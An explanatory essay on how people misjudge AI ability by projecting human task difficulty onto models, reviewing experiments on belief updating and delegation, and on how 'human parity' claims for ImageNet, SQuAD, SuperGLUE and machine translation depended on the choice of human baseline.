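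Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked for a habit they call human projection. Its simplest form is the projection of human difficulty, the assumption that what people find easy or hard is also easy or hard for an AI. Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that assumption, but it doesn't establish whether people make it or how far it misleads them.

### What a single failure should change

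Dreyfuss and Raux start from a model of how people judge one another, in which someone's chance of solving a problem rises with their ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. Less able people rarely solve hard problems and able people rarely fail easy ones, so success on a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. Test designers use models of this kind to estimate students' ability from their exam answers.

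Some invented numbers show how much depends on the model. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have high or low ability, and that a high-ability agent passes an easy problem 98% of the time and a low-ability one 60% of the time. The agent fails. High-ability agents fail 2% of the time and low-ability agents 40%, so the chance that this one has high ability is now

0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 5%.

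Now suppose the agent is an AI, and that how hard people find a problem does not predict whether the AI passes it. It passes 80% of problems if it has high ability and 50% if it has low ability. After the same failure, the chance that it has high ability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or about 29%.

The calculation also works for successes. Suppose high-ability people pass a hard problem 40% of the time and low-ability people 5%. The table gives the chance that a person has high ability after each possible observation, if that chance was 50% beforehand.

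| What the observer sees | If difficulty for people predicts the results | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy problem | 62% | 62% |
| Success on a hard problem | 89% | 62% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 5% | 29% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 39% | 29% |

An observer who wrongly applies the first column to an AI will be too impressed when it solves a hard problem and too disappointed when it fails an easy one. This will also distort the observer's predictions about everything else the AI might do. For example, after the AI fails an easy problem, the observer would give it about a 7% chance of solving the next hard one, while the second set of pass rates would give it 59%.

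Even the second column is based on the assumption that a single ability underlies all the results. If an AI's skills are separate enough, failing at one is almost no evidence about the others.

### The mathematics experiment

To find out which column people use, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty did not predict an AI's results. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems, ranging from fourth grade to high school, from TIMSS, an international test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong, with an average of about 42 answers per problem.

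ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, August 2023 version) got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It missed roughly one in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that nearly everybody solved. How difficult a problem was for people explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

Dreyfuss and Raux then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 911 predicted ChatGPT's results, and another group of 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen test-taker. Neither group knew about the other. For each of ten problems, participants gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the test-taker, had answered correctly.

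On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, compared with 64% for a person, but they expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, predicted success fell by about 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.7 points for the human. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems, which was too high, and about 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

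A likely reason for the gentler slope for ChatGPT is that people believe machines are better at mathematics. They may still project difficulty onto a machine quite fully, rather than half as much as onto a person. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-taker, the slope was 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

In the last part, each participant predicted how ChatGPT or the test-taker would do on one of ten very hard problems, saw the result on a second problem, and then predicted again. The second problem came from either the easiest or the hardest tenth. After exclusions for failed comprehension checks, 809 people made predictions about ChatGPT and 231 about a person.

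Beliefs changed in line with the first column of the table. The estimated coefficients imply that seeing ChatGPT succeed on a hard problem raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than seeing it succeed on an easy one, and that seeing it fail on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than seeing it fail on a hard one. Both effects are statistically significant but much smaller than the gaps in the invented example.

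Raux (2023), in *Human learning about AI performance*, registered both predictions before collecting the data, so this pattern did not come from searching the results afterwards. According to the registration, the experiment measured changes only in beliefs about hard problems because people already gave ChatGPT more than a 90% chance of solving easy ones, which left little room for a success to raise that estimate.

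### Deciding which work to give an AI

A user who sees dozens of observations instead of one might learn the real pattern. But Dreyfuss and Raux show that, in theory, someone who projects difficulty completely would never settle on using an AI for only some of the work. If the AI does better than people on hard problems, this person concludes that it is more able and must also do better on easy ones. If it does worse on easy problems, the person concludes that it must be worse at everything.

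One experiment tested a weaker version of this prediction with mathematics problems of two colours. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or the AI and saw after each one whether the chosen solver had succeeded. Finally, with more money at stake, they chose who should do ten problems of each colour. The best plan was to give the blue ones to people and the green ones to the AI.

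Half the participants worked with an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The others worked with a "black box" that had no human features. Among 117 participants, 34% of those with Morgan gave it all the problems, compared with 15% of those with the black box. A smaller share chose the best plan with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%; p = 0.046).

In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not lead more people to the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants did not realise which colour was harder for people, and they made this clear to the second group by labelling the problems grade school or high school. The evidence that a less human-like presentation improves decisions comes only from the second group, which was smaller.

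The mistake of giving everything to the AI did not lower scores much. It yields 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best plan and 10.1 for not using the AI at all. More than half of the people who worked with Morgan found the best plan, so most participants did not project as completely as the person in the theory. But after 60 rounds of feedback, a third of the Morgan group still used an AI for work that people did better.

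### The parenting chatbot

People can also project onto AI their own sense of which questions are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to one in a prepared collection and displays an answer that the site's staff have checked. When it fails, it gives a good answer to a different question.

Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back doesn't help, but a person might misread the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless, and a person would be much less likely to give it. Dreyfuss and Raux assembled five pairs of errors like these from real conversations. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but had judged that a reasonable human would be far more likely to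 make one misunderstanding than the other.

In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. Half saw the more reasonable errors and half the stranger ones. The strange errors lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable errors did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. The chatbot link was chosen by 39% of those who had seen strange errors and 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones.

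Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. That is about six and fifteen people, so the result for actual use is much less certain than the others.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, so its accuracy could not explain their disagreement. Users rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. A program that matches text can answer a question about car seats with a recommendation for baby food and still be right most of the time, but a human adviser who did so would probably have something badly wrong with them.

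Dreyfuss and Raux stop short of calling projection a bias, because a typical user knows very little about how an AI works and human performance is a natural place to start. Someone who ignored human performance and learned how well the AI does each kind of task separately would avoid the error, but might take so long that they missed out on a useful tool.

### From one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a wider range of subjects than school mathematics and parenting, with 79 kinds of task from law and medicine to logic puzzles. The researchers wanted to measure what they call the human generalisation function, which takes one question and whether a model got it right, and returns a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

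Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had done on a different question, and asked again. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. For instance, an answer about a television sitcom does not affect what people expect in arithmetic. So the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change beliefs, and gave those pairs more weight as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples.

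People generalise in fairly regular ways. On new pairs of questions, BERT predicted which ones would change people's beliefs much better than a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT estimated a 46% chance that someone would change their belief after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour does little to raise people's confidence that a model can answer a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowers it. The projection of human difficulty would predict this, though Vafa and colleagues warn that such readings of individual examples do not always hold.

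These expectations are often wrong. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out how much of an extra dollar of income a household would spend. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a simple sum with negative numbers, but it couldn't.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can give worse results if people misjudge where it is good. Imagine that one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second would do at least as well on any fixed test. But suppose a user gives the first model only arithmetic, and gives the second an equal mix of all three because it seems good at mathematics. The first will always be right, while the second will be wrong a third of the time.

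They then checked whether this happens with eight real models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. For each pair of questions they calculated the score

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the belief that it would answer correctly, and α sets how much wrong answers count. They added up the scores and divided by the highest total the model could have received. A user who relies on a model only when at least 50% sure corresponds to α = 1, and one who needs to be 99% sure corresponds to α = 99.

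GPT-4 scored highest for the 50% user, at 0.569, and for the 90% user. For the 99% user, it scored lowest of the eight models, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

The scores support a narrower claim, that people would have had slightly less warning of GPT-4's errors than of Alpaca's. When α is 99, nearly all of a model's score depends on the questions it got wrong and how much people doubted it on those questions. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have been roughly 62% confident, on average, in its wrong answers. For Alpaca the figure is about 61%. Because each score is a share of the model's own maximum, GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes, and people might still have run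 into far fewer errors from it than from Alpaca. The calculation also used BERT's estimates of what people would believe, not the choices of actual users.

### Predicting people and predicting machines

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison with people's answers to chemistry and logic questions. Participants were better at judging which other questions a person would get right than which ones a model would. They did not know whether an answer came from a person or an AI, so their general views of AI can't explain the difference.

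In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) found the same with a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. After playing it, 119 students watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings and guessed whether each would succeed. When they knew who was flying, they correctly predicted about 70% of a human's successful landings and 66% of the failures, but only 62% and 54% of an AI's. The figures were similar when they did not know who was flying. The human tended to steady the ship over the landing pad and then descend, while the AI often came down outside the flags and slid across the ground into place. The students did not notice that they had done worse with the AI when they estimated how many guesses they had got right.

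A person's skills usually come in familiar combinations, which observers can rely on without thinking. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan suggests that people may get better at predicting how language models behave simply by using them more.

### The Microsoft experiment

If people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, they should be less willing to use a system that fails at easy tasks than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction at Microsoft Research in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* and expected to confirm it.

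Earlier evidence supported Dreyfuss and Raux. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people the output of invented programs that sorted sentences from shoppers by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. Three of the programs were right 73% of the time, but people judged a program less accurate when its mistakes were on sentences that were easy to sort, such as one asking for lots of pockets and a hood. However, people may overlook mistakes on sentences they can't sort themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided this problem by telling participants whether each answer was right.

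In the Microsoft experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of linked boxes. The researchers divided them into six groups, varying whether the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams and whether those were the simplest or the most complex. Participants then wrote prompts for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool attempt each one, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what that chance was worth to them.

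More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a small gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

Two other results fit the original expectation better. Seeing easy errors made participants' answers significantly more negative on survey questions such as whether AI makes them more productive. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this second result in an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

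### What could reconcile the results

The Microsoft result doesn't rule out an effect from the kind of error. The researchers chose their sample to detect a difference of about five cents, and their data are compatible with a real difference of two or three cents. Even a large change in the number of errors barely changed the bids. Someone who cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to keep up its earlier success rate would bid 45 cents after seeing one error and 25 cents after seeing five. The actual bids fell by six cents instead of twenty. Participants may have doubted their own prompts or disliked the gamble, but either way the bids were an insensitive measure of what they thought of the tool.

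Averaging the bids across the new diagrams, which ranged from easy to hard, could also have hidden whether participants were projecting. A participant who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, while another who saw it fail on complex diagrams might do the reverse. Their average bids could be the same even though they expected the tool to succeed on different diagrams.

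Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear enough. In their experiment, all the errors fell at one end of the range of difficulty, the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, and participants saw a summary at the end. In the mathematics experiment, people saw only one result and had to infer the rest from what they already believed. More evidence may not be enough, though, since some people working with Morgan still misjudged it after 60 rounds. They had to notice that its success rate was the same on both colours, which is probably harder to spot than a run of failures on simple diagrams.

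How human the system seems may also matter. Giving the mathematics AI a name and a typing effect made people more likely to delegate everything to it. People don't think less of a calculator because it can't hold a conversation, and they may have judged the diagram-drawing tool more like a calculator because it has less personality than a chatbot.

Finally, the public may have learned since 2023 that AI's abilities are uneven, through stories about chatbots that pass professional exams and then miscount the letters in "strawberry". This is what Rambachan hoped for, and it would explain why errors on easy tasks mainly put off people who pay little attention to AI. But the experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute their different results to the passage of time without repeating one of the older designs.

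### Whether newer models are more like people

The mathematics experiment used GPT-3.5, and the most capable model that Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4. No one seems to have published a direct repeat of either study with a model from 2026. The Microsoft experiment is more recent, but the researchers arranged the errors in advance, so it tested people's reactions and not any particular model.

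People may project human difficulty onto AI less than they did in the older experiments, but only new experiments on people can show whether they do. Human difficulty may also have become a better guide to what is difficult for AI, which would make projecting it less of a mistake. Newer evidence on this second possibility is mixed.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared measures of how hard questions are for people with estimates of how hard they are for language models. On most sets of questions, the two had little or no positive correlation. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which looked at the difficulty of marking short written answers, reports that the questions on which human markers disagree are not reliably the ones that language models mark badly. Human markers may disagree because the marking rules are vague, whereas a model may mark an answer badly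 because of a child's spelling.

Other studies find a closer match. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language and found a rank correlation of 0.52 on average and 0.47 for GPT-5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for both, and 0 would mean that there was no relation. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation before they reach the end. The larger the model, the more closely the sentences that were hard for it matched those that were hard for people.

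The most recent of these studies, *The Shared Word* (2026), used Dutch word puzzles. Language models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. The researchers examined these puzzles and found no single explanation. Puzzles that are harder for people can also be harder for a model, even if the model solves most of the ones people miss.

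Human difficulty therefore predicts AI difficulty better in some areas than in others. An AI's failure on an easy task should lower an observer's estimate to nearly the 5% in the worked example if the two match closely, but only to something closer to 29% if they don't match at all. An observer who doesn't know which case applies should choose an estimate in between.

### Reading milestones

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raphaël Raux describes people as overreacting "to both hard successes and easy mistakes". These results also attract the most attention. Newspapers report that an AI has solved a famous mathematical problem, and people share screenshots of one miscounting letters. People rarely report easy successes, such as adding two numbers correctly, or hard failures, such as failing to cure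 cancer.

Someone who follows AI through the news therefore sees mainly successes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones, the two kinds of result whose significance projection exaggerates. In the worked example, an observer who projects human difficulty onto AI moves from 50% to 89% after a hard success, then down to 29% after an easy failure. If difficulty for people does not predict the AI's results, the estimate should instead move to 62% and then to 39%. The first observer swings between thinking that human-level AI has nearly arrived and thinking that it was mostly hype, although the evidence justifies much smaller changes.

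Projection could also make two observers disagree about the same system, if one judges its overall ability from its best results and the other from its worst. Someone who mostly sees its proofs would rank it above nearly everyone, while someone who mostly sees it miscount coffee mugs would rank it below a child. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of the mental processes behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking, so our intuitions about how their behaviour carries over from one task to another are far off. If that is right, seeing a more impressive proof or a more embarrassing mistake won't settle the disagreement.

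Results from a broad sample of tasks would help more, provided that nobody chose the tasks for their striking results. A single average is not enough. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because its users can't predict where it will fail. The important finding in the mathematics experiment was that ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the problems at every level, which nobody could have learned from its overall score of 82%.

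Apart from projection, failures on easy tasks matter because most jobs include many easy steps. If a system got each step right 82% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete ten steps in a row without a mistake only about 14% of the time. Its failures on easy problems would be weak evidence that it couldn't solve hard ones, but they would still justify supervising its work.

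## Claims of "human parity" in vision and language tests

A benchmark is a firmer basis for judging an AI than one or two striking answers, because it combines the results of hundreds or thousands of answers. Its makers often supply a human score, and when a machine reaches that score, people speak of human parity. In 2015 researchers announced that a program had surpassed people at recognising objects in photographs, and in 2018 that another had matched professional translators. Headlines reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. What these results meant depended on where the human scores came from, which few readers of the headlines would have known.

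### One annotator's score on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed to build programs that sorted photographs from it into 1,000 categories, such as "cowboy boot" and more than 120 kinds of dog. Many photographs show several things but have only one official label, so programs made five guesses about each photograph. The main measure, top-5 error, was the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label. The winning team's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014.

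*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports how well people classified the challenge's images. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories were on the list, so the human scores came from two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled another 1,500 with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category.

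*Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*, a Microsoft Research paper from February 2015, reported a program with an error rate of 4.94%. That is about two fewer errors per 1,500 photographs than the first annotator made. The annotator's score was based on 1,500 photographs and had a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so the two results were a statistical tie. The program also combined the predictions of six neural networks. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on a different set of photographs, slightly worse than the annotator's.

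The paper was more careful in its text than in its subtitle, and warned that the result did not mean machines were better at recognising objects in general, because they still made obvious mistakes in cases that are trivial for people. The annotator and the programs also made different kinds of errors. More than a third of the annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals or other closely related categories. About a fifth of the errors made by GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, while the annotator made no errors of that kind.

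Later accounts were less exact about who the human was. Andrej Karpathy's page for the labelling program credits the 5.1% error rate to "our best annotators", although one person achieved it. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) put the error rate of "a general human" at 5% to 10%, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives about 5% for "a trained human". The five untrained people in the comparison by AI Impacts had error rates of 11% to 26%.

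Depending on which of these people represents humanity, machines reached parity in 2012, in 2017 or at some point in between.

| Human score | Top-5 error | When the winning program did better |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 (16.4%) |
| Second annotator | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Best of the five untrained people | 11% | 2014 (6.7%) |
| First annotator | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
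| Both annotators together | 2.4% | by 2017 (2.25%) |

The last human score is generous because it counts a photograph as correct if either annotator got it right, which gives the pair ten guesses. It also comes from only 204 photographs. But letting two people pool their guesses seems fair if six networks can do the same.

The labels were also a problem. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that 0.3% of them were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the competition's 50,000 validation photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and put the figure at about 12%. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. If the labels on the final test photographs were wrong about as often, a program with an error of 2.25% must have matched many wrong labels. It could have done this by including both the right and the wrong label among its five guesses, or by learning the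 labellers' habits from 1.2 million training examples. The human annotators could also include both labels, but they had seen far fewer examples.

Strict labels also made programs look worse than they were. For *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), researchers showed online workers the photographs that a network had got wrong, together with its guesses. Counting the guesses that workers accepted as correct reduced the network's top-5 error from 6.44% to 1.94%. The human error rate of 5.1% was not rechecked in this way.

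### Who read for humanity

The best-known reading test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. The reader has to mark the shortest stretch of text that answers each question. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked up how the makers of SQuAD and other language benchmarks got their human scores.

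For the first version of SQuAD, its makers collected at least three answers to each question from paid online workers. They treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others as the correct answers. If one worker marked "1997" and the others marked "May 1997", strict scoring would count the human attempt as a mistake, even though everyone had understood the passage. The workers earned $9 an hour and were expected to answer five questions in two minutes. The best programs beat the "human performance" score by 8.3 percentage points, but that score partly measured how often workers under time pressure marked exactly the same words.

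In the second version, some questions had no answer in the passage, and the human score came from a majority vote among nearly five answers per question. The best programs led by only 4.1 points. The vote may not explain the smaller lead, because the questions had changed too, but voting can raise accuracy substantially. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time.

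The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) combined several tests of English into one score. Programs soon overtook its human baseline. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a harder successor, with tasks on which people were far ahead of machines. BERT, a leading language model of the time, trailed people by nearly 20 points. By the time Declerck and colleagues wrote, seven programs ranked above the human baseline.

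On six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from groups of five online workers voting on 100 questions, while the programs answered the whole test. On one task, the workers saw 3% of the questions. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the programs' lead, but nobody tested this by paying the same workers more.

They also found mistakes in the answer keys. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer when the question is whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad. Another question asks what affects the motion of an object, and the key accepts "mass of the object" but rejects "the object's mass". A sensible reader will lose points on such questions, whereas a program trained on thousands of examples from the same source may learn their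 quirks. In one kind of test, the reader must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Some programs did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because workers who had to write false statements often added a word such as "not".

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability in 2023. They add that, without fairer tests, nobody could claim people were still ahead either.

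### Translation by the sentence

Microsoft's claim about translation was better prepared than most. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) first discusses how to define parity, then compares the system with two human baselines. It reports that the system's translations of Chinese news were on a par with those of professional translators and significantly better than those of non-professionals recruited online.

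However, their definition made parity easier to achieve with a smaller experiment. People scored the human and machine translations, and the machine had reached parity if the scores showed no statistically significant difference. A difference can fail to reach significance because it is tiny or because the researchers collected too few scores to detect it. A safer definition would have set in advance the largest gap that would not matter, and then required evidence that the real gap was smaller.

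Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the claim a few months later. They asked judges to compare human and machine translations for accuracy and fluency, either one sentence at a time or as whole documents. The judges preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents.

Some translation errors can't be seen in a single sentence. If a translated article gives a company one English name in the first sentence and a different one in the fourth, each sentence is good English and may be a fair translation, but a reader will think there are two companies. When machine translation was poor, judges could find plenty of errors in single sentences. Whether they rated single sentences or whole documents became important only once the machines were good enough for somebody to claim parity.

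*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reports a separate examination of the claim, in which native speakers of Chinese and English found several problems with Microsoft's test data. These problems don't mean that Microsoft's measurements were false. A system can translate isolated sentences about as well as a professional and still be worse at translating whole news articles.

### The choices behind a parity claim

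Researchers can bring parity forward or put it off by choosing what to compare.

| Choice | Parity comes sooner with | Parity comes later with |
|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Untrained people or online workers | Specialists, such as professional translators |
| Training and incentive | Little practice, low pay, a rush | Long practice and a reason to do well |
| Unit | Single sentences | Whole documents |
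| Conditions | Programs that have studied thousands of similar questions, and people who have seen a few | The same questions and comparable preparation for both |
| Whose score counts | One typical person | The best person, or a group that votes |

The right human comparison depends on the question. A company that pays online workers to sort photographs wants to know whether a program does better than those workers, not whether it beats the best annotator in the world. Someone asking whether machines have exceeded human ability needs a much stronger opponent. Declerck and colleagues point out that chess researchers got this right by having Deep Blue play Garry Kasparov, while language researchers often treated "the human baseline" as a fixed level that everyone agreed on.

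They advise researchers to put as much effort into the people they test as into the programs. Researchers should train participants, pay them properly and report how many there were, where they came from and what instructions they had. The most useful suggestion may be to publish each person's answers, because readers can then work out the average, the best score or the result of a vote. The table of dates for ImageNet is possible only because the organisers reported their two annotators separately rather than as an average, which would have given a single date.

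### What the tests are called

In 1976 Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics". If a researcher calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND", he may fool other people and himself into thinking that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed the program understood. Mitchell applies this to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. A program that gets the top score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation seems to be good at general language understanding, and one headline said that Microsoft's model had "outperformed humans in natural-language understanding".

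McDermott's remedy of removing the names also works on headlines. Without them, the SQuAD result is that a program marks the expected words in a Wikipedia passage more often than an online worker does. That was impressive for its time, but few people would have concluded from that description that computers could read better than they could.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE are flawed in how they were built as well as in how they are named. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They think the benchmarks resemble this museum because each is a finite collection, assembled largely from what was available rather than from a theory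 of vision or language. A score on such a collection therefore lacks construct validity as a measure of "visual understanding" or "language understanding", although it may be a good way to compare programs on a particular job, such as transcribing speech.

A finite test can be a useful measure of a general ability. A driving test covers a few streets on one afternoon, but it is useful if people who pass it mostly drive safely elsewhere. Raji and colleagues' argument is stronger as an objection to how researchers chose the tasks, because nobody had shown that a program that did well on these would do well on others. In one older collection, researchers spent years getting better at classifying irises and mushrooms, without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

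Newer benchmarks often have the same gap. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a disputed definition of what they were measuring or no definition, and nearly half came without any argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless" and misleading. That is too strong, since a test that nobody has validated may still be good, although the people who use it can't tell whether it is.

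Researchers' sense of progress may depend on what they think of the tests. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people who work on language technology to rate eight tasks, including translation and question answering, on scales from 1 to 6. Where they thought more highly of the benchmarks, they also tended to see more progress. Perhaps good benchmarks help a field advance, perhaps people impressed by recent results become less critical of the tests that produced them, or perhaps some tasks are easier both to test and to automate. A survey this small, mostly of academic researchers, can't separate these explanations, but it does suggest that disputes about AI progress are partly disputes about the quality of the tests.

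### Whether flawed tests tracked real progress

Defenders of these benchmarks can reasonably reply that the machines were improving. The ImageNet competition used the same data from 2012 to 2014, so faulty labels can't explain why the winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7% in those years. Volkov and colleagues also found that correcting the labels raises the accuracy of programs trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, which doesn't overturn the results.

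The language tests also correctly indicated that machines were improving. In 2019, *SuperGLUE* predicted that reaching human level would take further progress in methods such as self-supervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled text. Language models learn largely this way, and by 2026 they were helping to make formally verified progress on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. People who dismissed the parity headlines as hype and expected language to remain out of reach for decades were more mistaken than those who concluded that machines could already read as well as people.

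The benchmarks were a much worse guide to a new kind of system, ChatGPT. An observer who relied on the leaderboards would have ranked it near the bottom, although it was more important than the specialised programs above it. In early 2023, it scored 58 on a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects on which people scored 100 and the leading programs about 99. Across a wide range of tasks it was on average 25% worse than specialised programs, and Declerck and colleagues set it aside as still far from human level. Unlike the specialised programs, ChatGPT had not trained for these tests, and it could also write a letter or explain a joke, which the tests didn't measure.

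ImageNet's original labels also understated performance, mainly that of general models that handle both text and images. The corrected labels raise these models' scores by 5% to 6%, several times the gain for programs trained on the original labels.

The trend in these scores was therefore more reliable than the point where a machine's score passed the human one. Even a flawed test, if it stays the same, can show that this year's program is better than last year's, at least when the programs are of the same kind. The crossing point also depends on the human score, which nobody had measured as carefully.

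### Humanity's First Exam

Most of the benchmarks from those years were built around tasks that seemed important, and machines eventually outscored people on them. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, was built around models' failures instead. On this test of easy questions, the five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every try.

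Kelly and colleagues took AI mistakes that people had shared widely on social media and wrote new questions of the same types. A question qualified only if people could solve it without special knowledge, a failure would look absurd, and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then attempted the first version of each question, with pen and paper but no calculator or internet.

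A single person was right on 90.8% of the questions in the final benchmark. By the standard that Microsoft used for ImageNet in 2015, the headline could have been that AI now beats people at the easiest questions anyone could think of. The comparison even favours people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved and that some model had failed. This selection lowered the models' scores and raised the human score, which was 80.3% before any questions were removed.

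The headline result has no human score for comparison, because nobody asked the same person to answer all four variants of a question four times each. If a person with 90.8% accuracy made errors at random, they would get all sixteen answers right only about 21% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, since people may repeatedly get the same few questions wrong, as models do. The 86% shows that the best models are less reliable than their single-try scores suggest, which matters to anyone who wants to leave one unsupervised, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

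A test built from questions that models have failed may still contain many that models usually answer correctly. Five models tried each question four times, and one wrong answer in the twenty was enough for the question to qualify. If every model had a 97% chance of getting a question right on each try, that question would still have about a 46% chance of qualifying. Newer models have also improved, and 16 of the 18 models in the final results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. This helps to explain how the test can produce scores of 97%. A reader who sees only the examples, such as a miscounted row of coffee mugs, could easily imagine that the models get most of the questions wrong.

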